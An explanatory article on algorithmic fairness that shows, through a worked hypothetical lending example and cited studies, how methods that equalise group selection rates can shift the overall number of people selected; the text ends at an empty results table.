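# How equalising group selection rates makes predictions hard to compare across deployments

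## Scores, cut-offs and selection rates

Banks, universities, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a university place, an interview or release before trial. These models often favour one group over another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed methods for adjusting a model until the groups fare equally on some measure. The simplest measure is the share of each group that the organisation selects.

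Selecting the same share of each group does not determine how many people the organisation selects in total. If half of all loan applicants would repay, two credit models can each predict repayment correctly for 75% of applicants and approve women and men at equal rates, while one approves 30% of all applicants and the other 70%. The first model wrongly refuses 22.5% of applicants, who would have repaid, and wrongly approves 2.5%, who then default. The second wrongly refuses 2.5% and wrongly approves 22.5%. A results table that reports only accuracy and the gap between groups' selection rates would show no difference between the models. Spreads of about this size occur with real data. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured overall selection rates from 0.5% to 39.3% across fairness methods on one census dataset.

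### From a score to a decision

Most of these models produce a score, a number for each person that users often read as the probability of some outcome. Here $X$ is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and credit history, and $Y$ is the outcome, with $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay and $Y=0$ if not. The score $S=s(X)$ is an estimate of the true probability $r(x)=P(Y=1\mid X=x)$, which nobody observes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that this estimate may be poor. Some scores don't lie between 0 and 1, such as those on a risk scale from 1 to 10.

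The lending example below treats repayment as the "positive" outcome. Many credit models instead predict default and call default positive, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe this as a frequent source of confusion.

A score is calibrated if the numbers can be taken at face value:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s)=s$$

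If a score is calibrated, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Calibration by group is the stronger condition that this also holds within each group $g$, so that $P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s$. Under either condition, the score describes everyone who shares it, not a single applicant.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Its model gives only five different scores, which are calibrated within each group.

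| Score | Group A applicants | Group A repayers | Group B applicants | Group B repayers | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 162 | 40 | 36 | 220 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 126 | 80 | 56 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 80 | 24 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 80 | 8 | 140 |
| Total | 600 | 372 | 400 | 184 | 1,000 |

Group calibration is a more realistic assumption than it may seem. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on census income data from California, Texas and Florida without any fairness adjustment, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

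The base rate of a group is the share whose true outcome is positive, $\pi_g=P(Y=1\mid G=g)$. Here it is 372/600, or 62%, for group A and 184/400, or 46%, for group B. With calibrated scores there is a shortcut, which Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, write as

$$\pi=\sum_i P(s_i)\,s_i$$

where $P(s_i)$ is the share of people with score $s_i$. The base rate is just the average score, so the lender can work out how many applicants would repay from the scores alone, before it lends to anyone.

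To act on a score the lender needs a cut-off $t$, also called a threshold. Applying it gives each person a yes-or-no label $\hat{Y}$, with $\hat{Y}=1$ if $S>t$ and $\hat{Y}=0$ otherwise. A single cut-off of 0.6 labels everyone in the top two bands "yes": 360 people in group A, 120 in group B, 480 in all. (With only five score values, any cut-off from 0.5 to just under 0.7 picks out the same people.)

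Calibration puts few limits on who is approved. Corbett-Davies and Goel use redlining as an example. A bank that scores people by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people in riskier districts. The invented lender could similarly give every member of group A the score 0.62 and every member of group B the score 0.46. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated in each group, but a cut-off of 0.6 would approve all 600 members of A and nobody in B.

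Where does the cut-off come from? Software often defaults to 0.5, which minimises the number of errors if the scores are true probabilities, but few organisations care equally about both kinds of error. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, work through the lender's choice. Let $\alpha$ be the profit on a repaid loan, $\beta$ the loss on a default, and $\gamma$ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending to someone who repays with probability $p$ earns $p\alpha-(1-p)\beta$ on average. That beats $\gamma$ when

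$$p>\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If a repaid loan earns 40, a default costs 60 and the money has no other use, the cut-off is 60/100 = 0.6. In their credit example, Barocas and colleagues assume that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. With that ratio, the cut-off rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, and the invented lender, using the same model on the same applicants, approves only the 220 people with a score of 0.9.

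A lender's funds can also limit how many loans it makes. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) observe in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that organisations typically enforce such limits by moving the cut-off. If the lender here had funds for exactly 600 loans, no cut-off would select exactly 600 people, because 480 score above 0.5 and 720 score 0.5 or more. The lender would have to approve the 480 and draw lots among the 240 people at 0.5 for the other 120 loans. Benger and Ligett prove that, for any fixed selection rate, this near-threshold rule gives the highest repayment rate among the people selected, provided the scores are calibrated. Borrowers would repay 440 of the 600 loans, or 73%.

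The decision rule is everything that turns scores into decisions: cut-offs, costs, quotas, capacity and lotteries. It often belongs to a different organisation (the deployer) from the one that built the model (the developer). When the rule is a single cut-off, the label and the decision are the same, and $\hat{Y}$ can stand for both.

### Comparing the groups

The overall selection rate is the share of all people who receive a positive decision, $P(\hat{Y}=1)$. Papers also call it the global selection rate, the positive decision rate or the acceptance rate. A group selection rate is the same share within one group, $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=g)$. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the applicants, then

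$$P(\hat{Y}=1)=w_A\,P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=A)+w_B\,P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=B)$$

The overall selection rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size. At the lender's cut-off of 0.6, the group rates are 360/600 = 60% and 120/400 = 30%, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=B)$$

The unadjusted lender misses parity by 30 percentage points. Under parity, the weights drop out of the identity and both group rates equal the overall rate. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) uses the identity this way for a college with a fixed number of places. The overall rate there is given in advance, so parity determines both group rates. When the overall rate isn't fixed, parity allows both group rates to be 5% or both to be 90%.

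Ratios have the same limitation. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people who work in or around fair lending in the United States. Several described testing models with adverse impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by the other's. The ratio here is 30/60 = 0.5, well below the 0.8 that people often associate with US discrimination law. Selection rates of 6% and 3% would also give 0.5.

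Demographic parity ignores who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this. First, an organisation can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Second, when base rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 62% of group A and 46% of group B, which violates parity.

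Their alternative compares people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B)$$

This probability is the true positive rate. At a cut-off of 0.6 the lender approves 288 of the 372 repayers in group A (77%) and 92 of the 184 in group B (50%). Equalised odds adds a second requirement, that people who would default also have the same chance of approval:

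$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=0,\,G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=0,\,G=B)$$

This is the false positive rate, which is 72/228 (32%) in group A and 28/216 (13%) in group B, so the lender fails both conditions of equalised odds.

All of these gaps occur with calibrated scores and one cut-off for everybody. They arise because repayers in the two groups are distributed differently across the scores in the table. Half of group B's repayers have scores of 0.5 or below, against fewer than a quarter of group A's. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect such gaps whenever risk is distributed differently across groups, and so regard them as poor evidence that a model is discriminatory. Barocas and colleagues accept the statistics but would still measure the gaps, because they show who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Here, a creditworthy applicant has a 50% chance of refusal in group B and a 23% chance in group A. Both points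 seem right, since a gap can arise without discrimination and still show who is harmed.

None of the three criteria sets a target for the overall selection rate. A lender can satisfy all of them exactly by refusing everybody or by approving everybody. Hardt and colleagues mention this trivial solution for equalised odds, and therefore look for the fair rule that also minimises expected loss. The loss assigned to each kind of error then strongly affects how many people the rule selects.

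### Measuring how good the predictions are

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the outcome, $P(\hat{Y}=Y)$. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves 380 people who repay and refuses 344 who would have defaulted, so 724 of the 1,000 labels are correct, an accuracy of 72.4%.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 moves the 240 people with a score of 0.5 from refusal to approval. Half of them repay, so the lender corrects 120 mistakes and makes 120 new ones, and accuracy stays at 72.4%. The outcomes still differ for the lender, because the number of loans rises from 480 to 720 and the number of defaults from 100 to 220.

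AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids the cut-off altogether. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With only five score values, ties are common, and the usual convention resolves them at random, as in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). That amounts to counting each tie as half:

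$$\text{AUC}=P(S^{+}>S^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S^{+}=S^{-})$$

where $S^{+}$ is the score of a random repayer and $S^{-}$ that of a random defaulter. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The lender has 556 × 444 = 246,864 such pairs. The repayer has the higher score in 72.2% of them and the two tie in 15.7%, so the AUC is 0.80. When scores are calibrated, nobody needs to wait for the repayments to compute this: *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a formula that uses only the score values and the share of people at each. Within the groups the AUC is 0.80 for A and 0.78 for B, so the model ranks people nearly as well in B as in A, despite the large gaps in selection.

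AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether the lender makes 480 loans or 720, and it can't be used to detect a loss of calibration. If every score were halved, the AUC would still be 0.80, but the highest score would be 0.45 and a cut-off of 0.6 would select nobody.

Lenders have no common way to judge a model. Black and colleagues found that some fair lending teams use AUC, while others use accuracy, a forecast of dollars lost, or a different measure of how well the scores separate borrowers who repay from those who default.

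### The families of fairness method

Surveys usually sort fairness methods by when they intervene, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the standard three families. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some groups' records more weight or altering the features. In-processing changes the training so that the model optimises for fairness as well as accuracy. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its cut-offs, labels or scores.

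Pre-processing and in-processing are training-time adjustments that require control over the data or the training. Post-processing, or post-hoc adjustment, needs only the scores and each person's group, so it is often the only option for an organisation that bought its model. The common objection is that it openly bases decisions on group membership, usually by setting a different cut-off for each group. US lenders are wary of anything similar. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed believed that using race or sex at any point in building a model, even to shrink a gap, risks breaking the law. Most interviewees reported a cruder remedy, which is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check whether the gap narrows.

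## How a fairness adjustment changes the number of people selected

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate but doesn't specify that rate, so a method that aims for parity has to set it some other way. A lender could satisfy parity by refusing everybody, or by ignoring the scores and allocating any number of loans by lottery. Usually nobody chooses the rate directly. It results from whatever else the method maximises, or from a cut-off left at its default value.

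Near the two extremes, even a heavily skewed model has a small gap. Write $r$ for the overall selection rate, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the group rates, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the groups' shares of the applicants. Since $r=w_Ar_A+w_Br_B$ and neither term can be negative, no group's rate can exceed $r$ divided by that group's share. The gap is largest when one group gets nothing, so

$$|r_A-r_B|\le\frac{r}{\min(w_A,\,w_B)}$$

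If the invented lender approves only 20 of its 1,000 applicants, the gap can't exceed 2%/0.4 = 5 percentage points. It reaches 5 points if all 20 loans go to group B, and 3.3 points if all 20 go to group A. Counting refusals instead of approvals gives the same bound with $1-r$ in place of $r$, so a model that approves nearly everyone also has a small gap.

One of the methods in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, accepts by default a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. The lender could give all 20 loans to group A and still pass. The ratio of the two rates would then be zero, so checking the ratio would reveal the disparity.

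Checking accuracy does little to rule out a model that refuses everybody when positive outcomes are rare, because the model is right about everyone whose outcome is negative. For the lender, its accuracy would be 44.4%, which is clearly poor. But researchers often test fairness methods on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Only 23.9% of the people in it do, according to Goethals and colleagues, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is right 76.1% of the time and has no gap between the groups' selection rates.

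### Separate cut-offs for each group

The most direct post-hoc adjustment keeps the scores and gives each group its own cut-off. For any common rate $q$, the lender can approve the top-scoring fraction $q$ of each group, breaking ties by lottery. The lender then needs a rule for choosing $q$.

Fairlearn, an open-source library from Microsoft, implements this in a tool named ThresholdOptimizer. For each group, the tool calculates how an objective such as accuracy changes as the group's selection rate rises from 0 to 100%. It adds these curves, weighted by group size, and picks the common rate at which the total is highest. If no single cut-off gives a group exactly that rate, the tool chooses at random between two cut-offs. By default, the constraint is demographic parity and the objective is accuracy.

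For the lender, the candidate common rates look like this:

| Common rate | People approved | Loans repaid | Defaults | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 52.4% |
| 30% | 300 | 254 | 46 | 65.2% |
| 60% | 600 | 440 | 160 | 72.4% |
| 80% | 800 | 524 | 276 | 69.2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 556 | 444 | 55.6% |

(These are expected values, since some rows need a lottery. Rates between the rows don't beat 60% either.)

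A method that maximises accuracy under parity would select 60% of each group, with an accuracy of 72.4%. The unadjusted lender approved 480 people with the same accuracy. A table of accuracy and gaps would therefore show the gap falling from 30 points to zero with no loss of accuracy, even though the lender would make 120 more loans and have 60 more defaults.

The extra loans all go to group B applicants with a score of 0.5, half of whom repay, so accuracy doesn't change. The tie is exact because the example uses round numbers, but near-ties should be common. Labels for people with scores near 0.5 are about as likely to be wrong as right, so changing many of them barely affects accuracy. The Fairlearn guide warns that exact parity often reduces accuracy a lot. That happens when the groups' scores differ more than they do here, but the number of people approved can change a lot even when accuracy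 barely falls.

Parity at 30% satisfies the fairness definition equally well, but it approves half as many people and is 7.2 points less accurate. A method that maximises accuracy would never choose it, though a method with a different objective could.

To see how the objective determines the common rate, let $c$ be the cut-off that the lender would use without any fairness constraint. That is 0.5 if it cares only about accuracy, and higher if defaults are expensive. Approving someone with score $s$ is then worth an amount proportional to $s-c$. Suppose the scores are calibrated within each group and spread continuously. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the group cut-offs that give the common rate $q$. Raising $q$ slightly admits people at both cut-offs, in proportion to group size, and adds value in proportion to $w_A(t_A-c)+w_B(t_B-c)$. At the best common rate this must be zero, so

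$$w_At_A+w_Bt_B=c$$

The two new cut-offs average out to the old one. The number of people selected doesn't have to stay the same, though. If group A's cut-off rises by $\delta/w_A$, group B's falls by $\delta/w_B$. For small shifts, the overall selection rate changes by roughly

$$\delta\,\big(f_B(c)-f_A(c)\big)$$

where $f_g(c)$ is the density of group $g$'s scores at the old cut-off. If group B's scores are more crowded around the cut-off than group A's, the adjustment selects more people. If group A's are more crowded, it selects fewer. The direction depends on where the old cut-off happens to fall on the two distributions, which has nothing to do with how unfair the model was.

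Equalising approval rates can raise or lower the number of loans the invented lender makes. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off is about 0.86, and the lender approves 220 people, 30% of group A and 10% of group B. Its profit, in units of the profit on one repaid loan, is 198 − 6 × 22 = 66. Raising group B's rate to 30% would increase approvals to 300 and result in a loss of 22. Lowering group A's rate to 10% would reduce approvals to 100 and result in a profit of 30, the most the lender can earn at any common rate. Maximising profit under parity therefore cuts the number of loans from 220 to 100, whereas maximising accuracy under parity raised it from 480 to 600 with the same applicants and scores.

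The change in the number of loans also depends on group size. A perfect predictor, for example, would approve the 556 people who repay, 62% of group A and 46% of group B. The lender can equalise these rates by approving 64 defaulters in group B, which lowers accuracy by 6.4 points and raises the total to 620, or by refusing 96 repayers in group A, which lowers accuracy by 9.6 points and reduces the total to 460. Keeping the total at 556 would take about 38 mistakes in each group and lower accuracy by 7.7 points. Accuracy is highest when the method changes only the smaller group. Here that is group B, which is also approved less often, so the total rises, but it would fall if the less often approved group were the larger one. In both cases, holding the number of loans fixed lowers accuracy more than changing only the smaller group, so maximising accuracy favours letting the number change.

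Some of Fairlearn's other objectives lead to the trivial solutions. Under demographic parity, a user can set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise the selection rate, the true positive rate or the true negative rate (the share of negative cases correctly refused). Maximising the selection rate means approving everybody. For this lender, so does maximising the true positive rate, because every score band contains some repayers. Maximising the true negative rate means refusing everybody. No documented setting lets the user fix the number of people selected.

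### Flipping labels near the cut-off

Reject option classification changes only the labels predicted with the least confidence. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, motivate it with a model of bias in which a decision maker first judges each person on merit, then adds a little for members of the favoured group or subtracts a little for members of the disadvantaged one. This changes the outcome only for people near the borderline, so the method revisits those decisions.

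The method takes a parameter $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1, which defines a critical region of scores from $1-\theta$ to $\theta$. Inside the region, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets a "yes" and everyone in the favoured group gets a "no". Outside it, the usual cut-off of 0.5 applies. Kamiran and colleagues show that this amounts to weighting errors differently for the two groups. Wrongly refusing a member of the disadvantaged group counts $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times as much as wrongly approving one, and the ratio is reversed for the favoured group. With $\theta=0.6$, the ratio is 1.5.

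Those costs imply a cut-off of $1-\theta$ for the disadvantaged group and $\theta$ for the favoured group. Except for ties, the method is therefore equivalent to setting separate cut-offs at equal distances from 0.5. In the textbook account in *Post-processing Algorithms*, the selection rate rises in one group and falls in the other. The total number selected stays the same only if the region contains as many refused members of the disadvantaged group as approved members of the favoured one.

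For the lender, a $\theta$ of 0.6 puts the 240 people with a score of 0.5 in the critical region, all of whom the usual rule refused. The method approves the 120 in group B and still refuses the 120 in group A, which again gives parity at 60% and 600 loans. Widening the region to $\theta=0.7$ refuses 180 more people in group A and approves 80 more in group B. The total drops to 500 loans, and group B's approval rate is now 50 percentage points higher than group A's.

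According to its source code, the AIF360 implementation also varies the centre of the critical region instead of keeping it at 0.5. It tries 100 centres between 0.01 and 0.99, with 50 widths for each. From these 5,000 combinations, it keeps those with a gap of at most 5 points and picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

Balanced accuracy gives the rarer outcome more weight per person. Approving someone with score $s$ raises balanced accuracy when $s/\pi>(1-s)/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate, which simplifies to $s>\pi$. So before any fairness constraint, the best cut-off for calibrated scores is the base rate, which is 0.556 for the lender and about 0.24 for a dataset like Adult. In the demonstration notebook *demo reject option classification.ipynb*, the best cut-off without fairness constraints is 0.2674.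 Someone who runs this version on data with few positive cases should expect it to select many more people than a cut-off of 0.5 would, mostly because of this weighting, which doesn't depend on group membership.

AIF360 also contains a second version of the method, written for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. By default, this version fixes the centre at 0.5 and the margin at 0.1. Differences in such settings may help explain why reject option classification selected 39.3% of people in the Adult dataset in *Reranking Individuals* but only about 9% in *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023).

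### Random flips for equalised odds

Equalised odds needs two equalities, one for people who would repay and one for people who would default. Separate cut-offs usually can't deliver both, so Hardt and colleagues add randomness. In the simplest version, the method sees only each person's group and original label. For each group $g$ it chooses two probabilities: $p_g$, the chance that a "yes" stays a "yes", and $q_g$, the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes". The group's new true positive rate is

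$$\text{TPR}'_g=p_g\,\text{TPR}_g+q_g\,(1-\text{TPR}_g)$$

and the same formula with false positive rates gives $\text{FPR}'_g$. With two groups there are four unknowns. The requirements $\text{TPR}'_A=\text{TPR}'_B$ and $\text{FPR}'_A=\text{FPR}'_B$ are linear in them, and so is the expected loss. The best choice is therefore the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

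If the lender starts from its labels at a cut-off of 0.6 and minimises the number of errors, the solution is $p_A=0.718$, $q_A=0$, $p_B=1$ and $q_B=0.112$. In group A, each approved applicant has a 72% chance of staying approved. In group B, every approval stands and each refused applicant has an 11% chance of being approved. On average the lender approves 258 people in group A and 151 in group B, or 410 in total after rounding, down from 480 before the adjustment. Accuracy falls to 65.2%.

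These flips don't depend on the scores. About 102 people in group A lose their loans, and half of them have a score of 0.9. About 31 people in group B get loans, including nine with a score of 0.1.

Hardt and colleagues also give a version that starts from the scores. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off in each group, then finds the best point that both groups can reach, possibly by mixing cut-offs at random. For the lender, that point is where group B's cut-off drops just below 0.5, giving a true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 41%. Matching those rates in group A takes some randomisation. The lender then approves 640 people with an accuracy of 72.2%.

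The same fairness criterion, applied to the same applicants with the same objective, reduces the number of loans from 480 to 410 or raises it to 640, depending on whether the method starts from labels or scores. Only a third of the applicants refused in group B would repay, and a method that has only labels cannot pick out the better ones. Equalising by approving fewer people in group A then does less damage to the objective. With scores, the method can approve the refused group B applicants who score 0.5 and leave the rest refused.

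Both versions of equalised odds post-processing are in use. *Reranking Individuals* used the AIF360 version, which flipped labels at random, while ThresholdOptimizer works from scores whenever the model provides them. Two teams could both report that they post-processed a model for equalised odds, even though one raised the selection rate and the other lowered it.

### Changing the data or the training

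The post-hoc methods described above leave the scores unchanged. Training-time methods produce new scores, which research comparisons usually convert into labels using the default cut-off of 0.5. The adjustment moves people across this fixed cut-off, and the number who end up above it is a by-product.

Reweighting is the easiest case to calculate. Before training, it gives each record a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome:

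$$W(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

Each weight is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In group B, repayers get a weight of 1.21 and defaulters 0.82. In group A, repayers get 0.90 and defaulters 1.17. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 55.6%, the same as the overall base rate before weighting.

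Suppose the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through other inputs, and fits the weighted data perfectly. In each group, the odds of repayment, $s/(1-s)$, are then multiplied by the odds at the overall base rate divided by the odds at the group's own base rate. That factor is 0.77 for group A and 1.47 for group B, which gives these new scores:

| Original score | New score, group A | New score, group B |
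|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves the top two bands in group A and the top three in group B, so reweighting also ends up at parity with 600 loans. The weights preserved the overall base rate, and the average score hardly moved, from 0.556 to 0.557. The number of people above 0.5 still rose by 120. Holding the class balance of the training data fixed, as several pre-processing methods do, therefore doesn't hold the selection rate fixed. (A real model wouldn't fit the weighted data perfectly, and it might not reach exact parity either.)

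The disparate impact remover edits the inputs instead. It changes features such as income so that they carry less information about the group, while keeping the order of people within each group. One way is to replace each person's value with the value at the same percentile of a distribution that all groups share. The choice of shared distribution affects how many people the model selects. Suppose the lender's only input is a number equivalent to the original score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model selects 60% of each group if the remover moves group B onto group A's distribution, and 30% of each if it moves group A onto group B's. A compromise between the two distributions would give a rate between 30% and 60%.

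Learned fair representations go further and replace all the inputs. An algorithm learns a new description of each person, meant to remove whatever correlates with the group and keep as much other information as possible. If it removes too much, the model can barely distinguish between people, and its scores cluster around the base rate. In the extreme case, everyone's score is the base rate. A cut-off of 0.5 would then approve all 1,000 of the lender's applicants, where the base rate is 55.6%, but select nobody in Adult, where it is 23.9%.

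Something like this probably happened in *Reranking Individuals*, where learned fair representations produced the overall selection rate of 0.5% on Adult. Goethals and colleagues report that the model's AUC was 0.50 among women and 0.51 among men, so it ranked people within each group almost at random. The selection rates of the two groups differed by half a percentage point. Women are about a third of the people in the dataset, so at an overall rate of 0.5% the gap could not have exceeded 1.5 points, whoever the model selected. The small gap is therefore very weak evidence that the method treated women and men alike.

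Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts the outcome, and the other, the adversary, tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output. In a common form, training solves

$$\min_\theta\Big[L_Y(\theta)-\lambda\min_\phi L_G(\theta,\phi)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the predictor and the adversary, $L_Y$ is the predictor's loss on the outcome, $L_G$ is the adversary's loss on the group, and $\lambda$ determines how much the predictor gains from a bad guess by the adversary. The adversary does worst when the score distributions of the two groups look alike. Raising group B's scores, lowering group A's and squeezing both towards the middle would all achieve this. A constant score for everyone defeats the adversary completely, and only the term $L_Y$ discourages it. As $\lambda$ grows, that term counts for less.

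Constrained training writes the fairness condition into the optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta L_Y(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|r_A(\theta)-r_B(\theta)|\le\varepsilon$$

The constraint again limits only the difference between the groups' selection rates. A selection rate jumps whenever somebody's score crosses the cut-off, but most training algorithms need quantities that change smoothly. Many methods therefore constrain a smooth substitute, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. Groups with equal average scores can still have different shares of people above the 0.5 cut-off, so the labels may still miss parity. Goethals and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested left a gap, so an organisation that needs parity would have to adjust the labels a second time, which can change the overall selection rate again.

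In theory, the stage at which a method intervenes need not affect how many people are selected. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that, for several common fairness measures including demographic parity, the most accurate fair rule is a set of group-specific cut-offs. It then derives a resampling method, a cost-weighted training method and a post-hoc method, all designed to reach this rule. If every method reached it, they would all select the same number of people (apart from ties), because the accuracy objective determines the common rate. Parity therefore need not make the selection rate arbitrary in principle.

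It doesn't help much with the methods in common use, though. Some maximise balanced accuracy, or a training loss that only approximates accuracy, and some lose information. The number that the optimal rule selects is also optimal only for accuracy. In the lender's case that number is 600, whether or not the lender has the money for 600 loans.

### Levelling down

An adjustment that reduces the overall selection rate can harm the favoured group without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell called this "levelling down" in 2023. The lender with expensive defaults levels down when it reaches parity by refusing 120 people in group A, 90% of whom would have repaid, while group B's selection rate stays at 10%.

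Krco and colleagues give a small example in which a biased model can become fair either by refusing a man it used to accept or by accepting a woman it used to refuse. Both results have the same accuracy and fairness score, but the first accepts a third of the applicants and the second accepts two thirds. In their experiments on the Adult dataset, all but one of the methods for demographic parity worked mainly by moving members of the favoured group into the undesirable class. They point out that differences in the number accepted become a practical problem when an organisation has a minimum or maximum number of people it can accept, as in hiring for a fixed number of positions.

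Levelling down can also affect the quality of predictions. In an example from the Fairlearn user guide, a model predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, with equalised odds across six racial categories. The model ranks Asian patients more accurately than the others. To equalise error rates, the adjusted rule ignores Asian patients' scores 44.5% of the time and instead predicts a return with a probability of 51.1%, whatever the patient's condition. The guide calls this "leveling down" because the predictions get worse for one group without getting better for any other.

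Whether an adjustment counts as levelling down depends on the organisation's selection rates before the adjustment. With parity at 30%, the invented lender selects the same 300 borrowers (180 from group A and 120 from group B) whichever cut-off it used before. If that cut-off was 0.6, parity halves group A's rate and leaves group B's unchanged, which is levelling down. If it was 0.86, parity leaves group A's rate unchanged and triples group B's. Someone who sees only the adjusted model can't tell which of these happened.

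Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality constraint with a limit on harm. In the notation of *Resource-constrained Fairness*, in which Goethals and colleagues set out the proposal, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_g(\theta)\le h\ \text{ for every group }g$$

where $H_g$ is the harm to group $g$ and $h$ is the most that anyone should accept. If the harm is being refused, this is a minimum selection rate for every group. If the harm is that a test misses a cancer, it is a minimum true positive rate. A method can't satisfy the constraint by making a better-off group worse off, because only the groups above the limit need to change.

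If the lender with a cut-off of 0.6 must approve at least 50% of each group, Group A stays at 60% and Group B rises from 30% to 50%. The lender approves 80 more people, drawn by lot from those with a score of 0.5, and makes 560 loans in total. A gap of 10 percentage points remains between the groups. A minimum of 60% would close the gap and raise the total to 600 loans. The overall rate can never fall below the minimum, so the lender cannot refuse everybody, but it can still approve everybody.

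The difficulty then lies in choosing $h$. Goethals and colleagues compare this choice to how doctors and data scientists already agree on an acceptable detection rate for a cancer test. They give two reasons not to set the limit at zero, which would mean a loan or a follow-up scan for everyone. The first is that being selected can itself do harm, since a borrower who defaults may go bankrupt and an unnecessary medical procedure carries risks. The second is that resources are limited. For the lender with expensive defaults, even a minimum of 30% turns a profit of 66 into a loss of 22, so it would probably reject such a constraint unless somebody else covered the cost.

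The number of extra people selected through levelling up also depends on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, raising the disadvantaged group's selection rate to the other group's rate increases the overall rate by the disadvantaged group's share of applicants times the gap. For the lender with a cut-off of 0.6, the increase is 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points, or 120 loans. For equal opportunity, Goethals and colleagues note that an organisation may have to select everyone in the disadvantaged group. Under equal precision, where the same share of selected people in each group turn out positive, levelling up may be impossible.

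With a fixed number of places, levelling up and equalising harm lead to the same result. Goethals and colleagues prove this for harms that fall as a group's selection rate rises. An organisation that wants to minimise the worst-off group's harm can give that group any unused places and move places to it from better-off groups, until every place is used and all groups suffer equal harm. Some people in the favoured group then lose out, which no adjustment could avoid without more places. Goethals and colleagues therefore apply the criticism of levelling down, when places are limited, only to an organisation that deliberately leaves some of them unused. An example would be a lender with money for 220 loans that makes only 100 in order to reach parity.

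## How far selection rates moved in experiments

When the invented lender equalised its approval rates, the number of loans could rise by a quarter or fall by more than half. The effect on real data is hard to find, because benchmark studies of fairness methods usually report accuracy and the gaps between groups but not the overall selection rate. *Reranking Individuals*, the source of the 0.5% and 39.3% mentioned earlier, reports that rate for every method.

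### Seven methods on five datasets

Goethals and colleagues trained a small neural network (one hidden layer of 200 units) on each of five datasets and applied seven fairness methods with default settings. Six methods came from AIF360, and the seventh, threshold optimisation, came from Fairlearn. The meta fair classifier, the only method not described earlier, takes a fairness measure as an input and trains a model to do well on it.

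Besides Adult, with 48,842 people, they used Dutch Census, where the task is to predict which of 60,420 people have a prestigious occupation. COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the positive outcome is not reoffending within two years. In Law Admission the model predicts which of 20,798 law students will pass the bar exam, and in Student Performance which of 649 pupils will score above average in mathematics. These are the overall selection rates:

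| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch Census | Law Admission | Student Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
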